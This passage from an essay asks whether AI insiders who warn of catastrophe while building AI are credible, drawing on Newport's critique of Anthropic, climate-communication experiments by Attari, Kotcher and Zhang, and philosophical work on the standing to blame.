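2. If they don't believe it, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.
3. Either way, their conduct is indefensible.

The first premise is the weak one. A company might believe in the danger and also believe that stopping while others continue would increase it. That belief may be wrong, but Newport needs to show that it is. The Ford example doesn't help him, because Ford could end the danger from its trucks by recalling them, whereas Anthropic can't end the danger from OpenAI's models by withdrawing its own.

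Newport's advice to the companies also has a problem. He wants them to behave like ordinary makers of consumer products, explaining the benefits and affirming that they have no intention of causing existential damage. A company that did this while still fearing a catastrophe would be doing something close to what the cigarette makers did. One of his readers made a similar point, commenting that fossil fuel companies knew about the risks of their business in the 1970s and concealed them. Newport would presumably want such a company to stop building as well as stop warning, but if it only stopped warning, the public would be worse off.

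In September, after Hubinger and Marks had replied to Coxon, Newport believed they meant what they said and was appalled. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he portrays them as believers in a kind of technological salvation. He does not share their fear, because he doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. But he thinks that agents with hacking tools and few safety checks that run for days without supervision could do great harm without being superintelligent. He wants companies to stop developing such agents, and says this would have essentially no effect on projected revenue.

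He gives no figures for that claim, and it is doubtful, since OpenAI and Anthropic both hope agents will soon do long research projects for them. Some tests with hacking tools are also useful, because a company that never removed a model's guardrails would not know what a criminal could do after removing them.

Newport's position is still valuable because it separates charges that other critics combine. He thinks Hubinger is sincere and probably wrong about extinction, and objects to Anthropic anyway. People who see a one in ten chance of killing everyone and carry on are accepting a risk that most of the public would reject, and being honest about it doesn't entitle them to take it. But a builder who sees no danger is no more trustworthy, because he has less reason to test what he makes. The argument therefore supports having somebody else decide how much risk all the companies may take,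 rather than moving the work from Anthropic to a less worried company. Newport ends by suggesting that Congress act.

Many Americans seem to make a similar distinction about Musk. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) quoted his claim that AI is a greater danger than nuclear warheads. Many respondents took the warning seriously, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk.

### Experiments on conduct and credibility

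The best experiments on whether audiences punish experts for inconsistency come from climate science. For *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) recruited 3,646 American adults online. Each read about a talk in which a leading climate researcher advised people to use less energy and recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. Someone in the audience then asked how much energy he used at home. Half read that he had a modest home and a low energy bill, and the rest that he had a large home and a high bill.

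On a scale from −1 to +1, the researcher's average credibility was 0.51 when his heating bill was low and 0.07 when it was high. Support for the policies he advocated also fell by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, except for renewable energy, where the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. His heating bill has no bearing on whether a carbon tax would work, so these participants, like critics of AI insiders, partly let a man's conduct count against his proposal.

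The fall in credibility is less dramatic than it looks, because one of the six questions in the score asked whether the researcher's behaviour was consistent with his advice. A high energy bill would lower scores on that question even among people who trusted everything he said about the climate. The effect on policy support, which doesn't have this problem, is much smaller. Attari and colleagues also report that people who found the researcher credible were far more likely to support a carbon tax, but some of them may have trusted him because they already supported the tax.

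In an earlier experiment with 1,772 participants, the same team tested whether a researcher could regain credibility by changing his habits. Some people read that he still flew around the world or wasted energy at home, and others that he had cut back partly or completely. Researchers who had changed their ways, even partly, were about as credible as those in a previous study who had always had a small footprint. The participants were younger and more liberal than most Americans, they read about an invented person, and nobody checked whether their opinions lasted.

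Advocacy seems to harm credibility less than inconsistency does. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed American adults a short biography of Dave Wilson, a fictional climate scientist, and one of his Facebook posts. The study had 1,235 participants, according to The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy*. The posts represented six levels of advocacy, from reporting a recent finding to recommending a specific policy. PsyPost (2017) reports that five of the six did not harm his credibility. The exception was a call for more nuclear power plants, which suggests that people objected to that policy rather than to a scientist recommending one. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the result but warned colleagues not to treat it as a "green light" to say anything they liked.

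Party politics is much riskier. In 2020 the journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested the effect on 4,260 Americans the following summer. Half read about the endorsement and half about Nature's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, the endorsement reduced trust that Nature was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, a large effect. When Zhang offered participants articles about vaccines and new variants of the virus, 37% of the Trump supporters in the control group asked for Nature's. The endorsement cut that share by 14 percentage points. It also slightly reduced Trump supporters' trust in American scientists generally. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and almost nobody changed their mind about either candidate.

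### How far the results apply to AI

Research on warnings about AI has not yet tested the effect of the messenger's conduct in this way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk by Nate Soares at Harvard. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 20% lowered it. The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author. He also doesn't build AI, so it is unclear how the audience would have reacted to someone who does.

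For *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), Engagious showed focus groups a script about AI risk that referred to Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, and many participants thought it implausible fearmongering. In the next round, the firm replaced the three men with an account of the Hugging Face attack, and the script became much more persuasive. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious changed the messengers and the evidence at the same time, so it is unclear which made the difference. But an insider who wants people to believe him would probably do better to describe an incident than to rely on his title.

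A fairly cheap survey experiment could settle the question. A few thousand people would read the same warning from an AI researcher, randomly described as still training models, as having moved to safety work, or as having resigned and given up his shares. They would then answer separate questions about whether he meant the warning, whether the danger was real, and whether the government should act.

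Until then, the climate results are only a rough guide. Audiences could judge an AI researcher more harshly than a climate researcher who uses a lot of energy at home, because the AI researcher's work helps create the danger he describes. But the climate researcher was telling people to do what he would not do himself, while most AI insiders ask the public only to support regulation. Insiders also have current knowledge from building AI, so an audience might trust a researcher less for staying at Anthropic and still want to hear what he has learned there.

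Kotcher's result suggests that insiders can recommend laws without losing much trust, although his fictional scientist owned no shares in a power company. Zhang's result suggests that if a company spends heavily on elections and becomes identified with one party, the other party's voters may ignore its safety reports, even the accurate ones. The finding about reformed climate researchers is more encouraging. It suggests that an insider may not have to resign to be believed, and that moving to less dangerous work might restore much of his credibility.

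### Who may demand a sacrifice

People who accuse insiders of hypocrisy may be hypocrites themselves. A critic might own shares in Anthropic's chip supplier, or use Claude to draft an article telling the company's engineers to resign. Philosophers discuss this as a question of standing, meaning whether someone is entitled to blame another person, even for something that really is wrong.

G. A. Cohen argued in 2006 that critics can lose their standing to condemn an act if they have done something similar or worse, or if they share responsibility for the act itself. R. Jay Wallace later argued that hypocritical blame is wrong because the hypocrite treats other people's conduct as open to criticism while protecting his own, as though he mattered more than they do.

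On Cohen's account, a critic who pays for a chatbot keeps most of her standing to blame a researcher, because users contribute far less than builders, a point Mowshowitz made against Scott Alexander. A venture capitalist who has put millions into OpenAI has much less standing, and if he urges its staff to give up their shares while keeping his own, he fits Wallace's description exactly. Someone whose pension fund owns Nvidia shares is closer to the chatbot user, since she probably never chose the investment and could not easily leave it.

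Customers can also have standing to criticize a company because it puts them in danger. A passenger who buys a ticket helps to fund an airline, but she can still blame it for skipping an engine inspection, because she didn't agree to fly in an unchecked aircraft. Users of AI have agreed to even less, since the catastrophe that insiders describe would also kill people who had never used a chatbot.

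A critic who loses standing can still be right. If the venture capitalist tells an engineer that her work endangers the public, she can fairly tell him to look at his own conduct first, but his conduct doesn't show that her work is safe or that she may carry on with it. People who demand a law that would bind everyone hardly need special standing, because they aren't exempting themselves.

Critics who want to blame individuals could easily strengthen their position by cancelling their own subscriptions to AI products. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, has called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products, which Newport considers a good start. Cancelling a subscription is a trivial sacrifice compared with resigning, but it removes the easiest reply to these critics, which is that they also give the companies money.

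Lacking the standing to criticize is a bigger problem for insiders who blame one another. A chief executive who condemns his rivals for racing while he trains a larger model is doing what he condemns, on the same scale and for the same reasons. His rivals may ignore him even if he is right, and his best answer is to slow down first.
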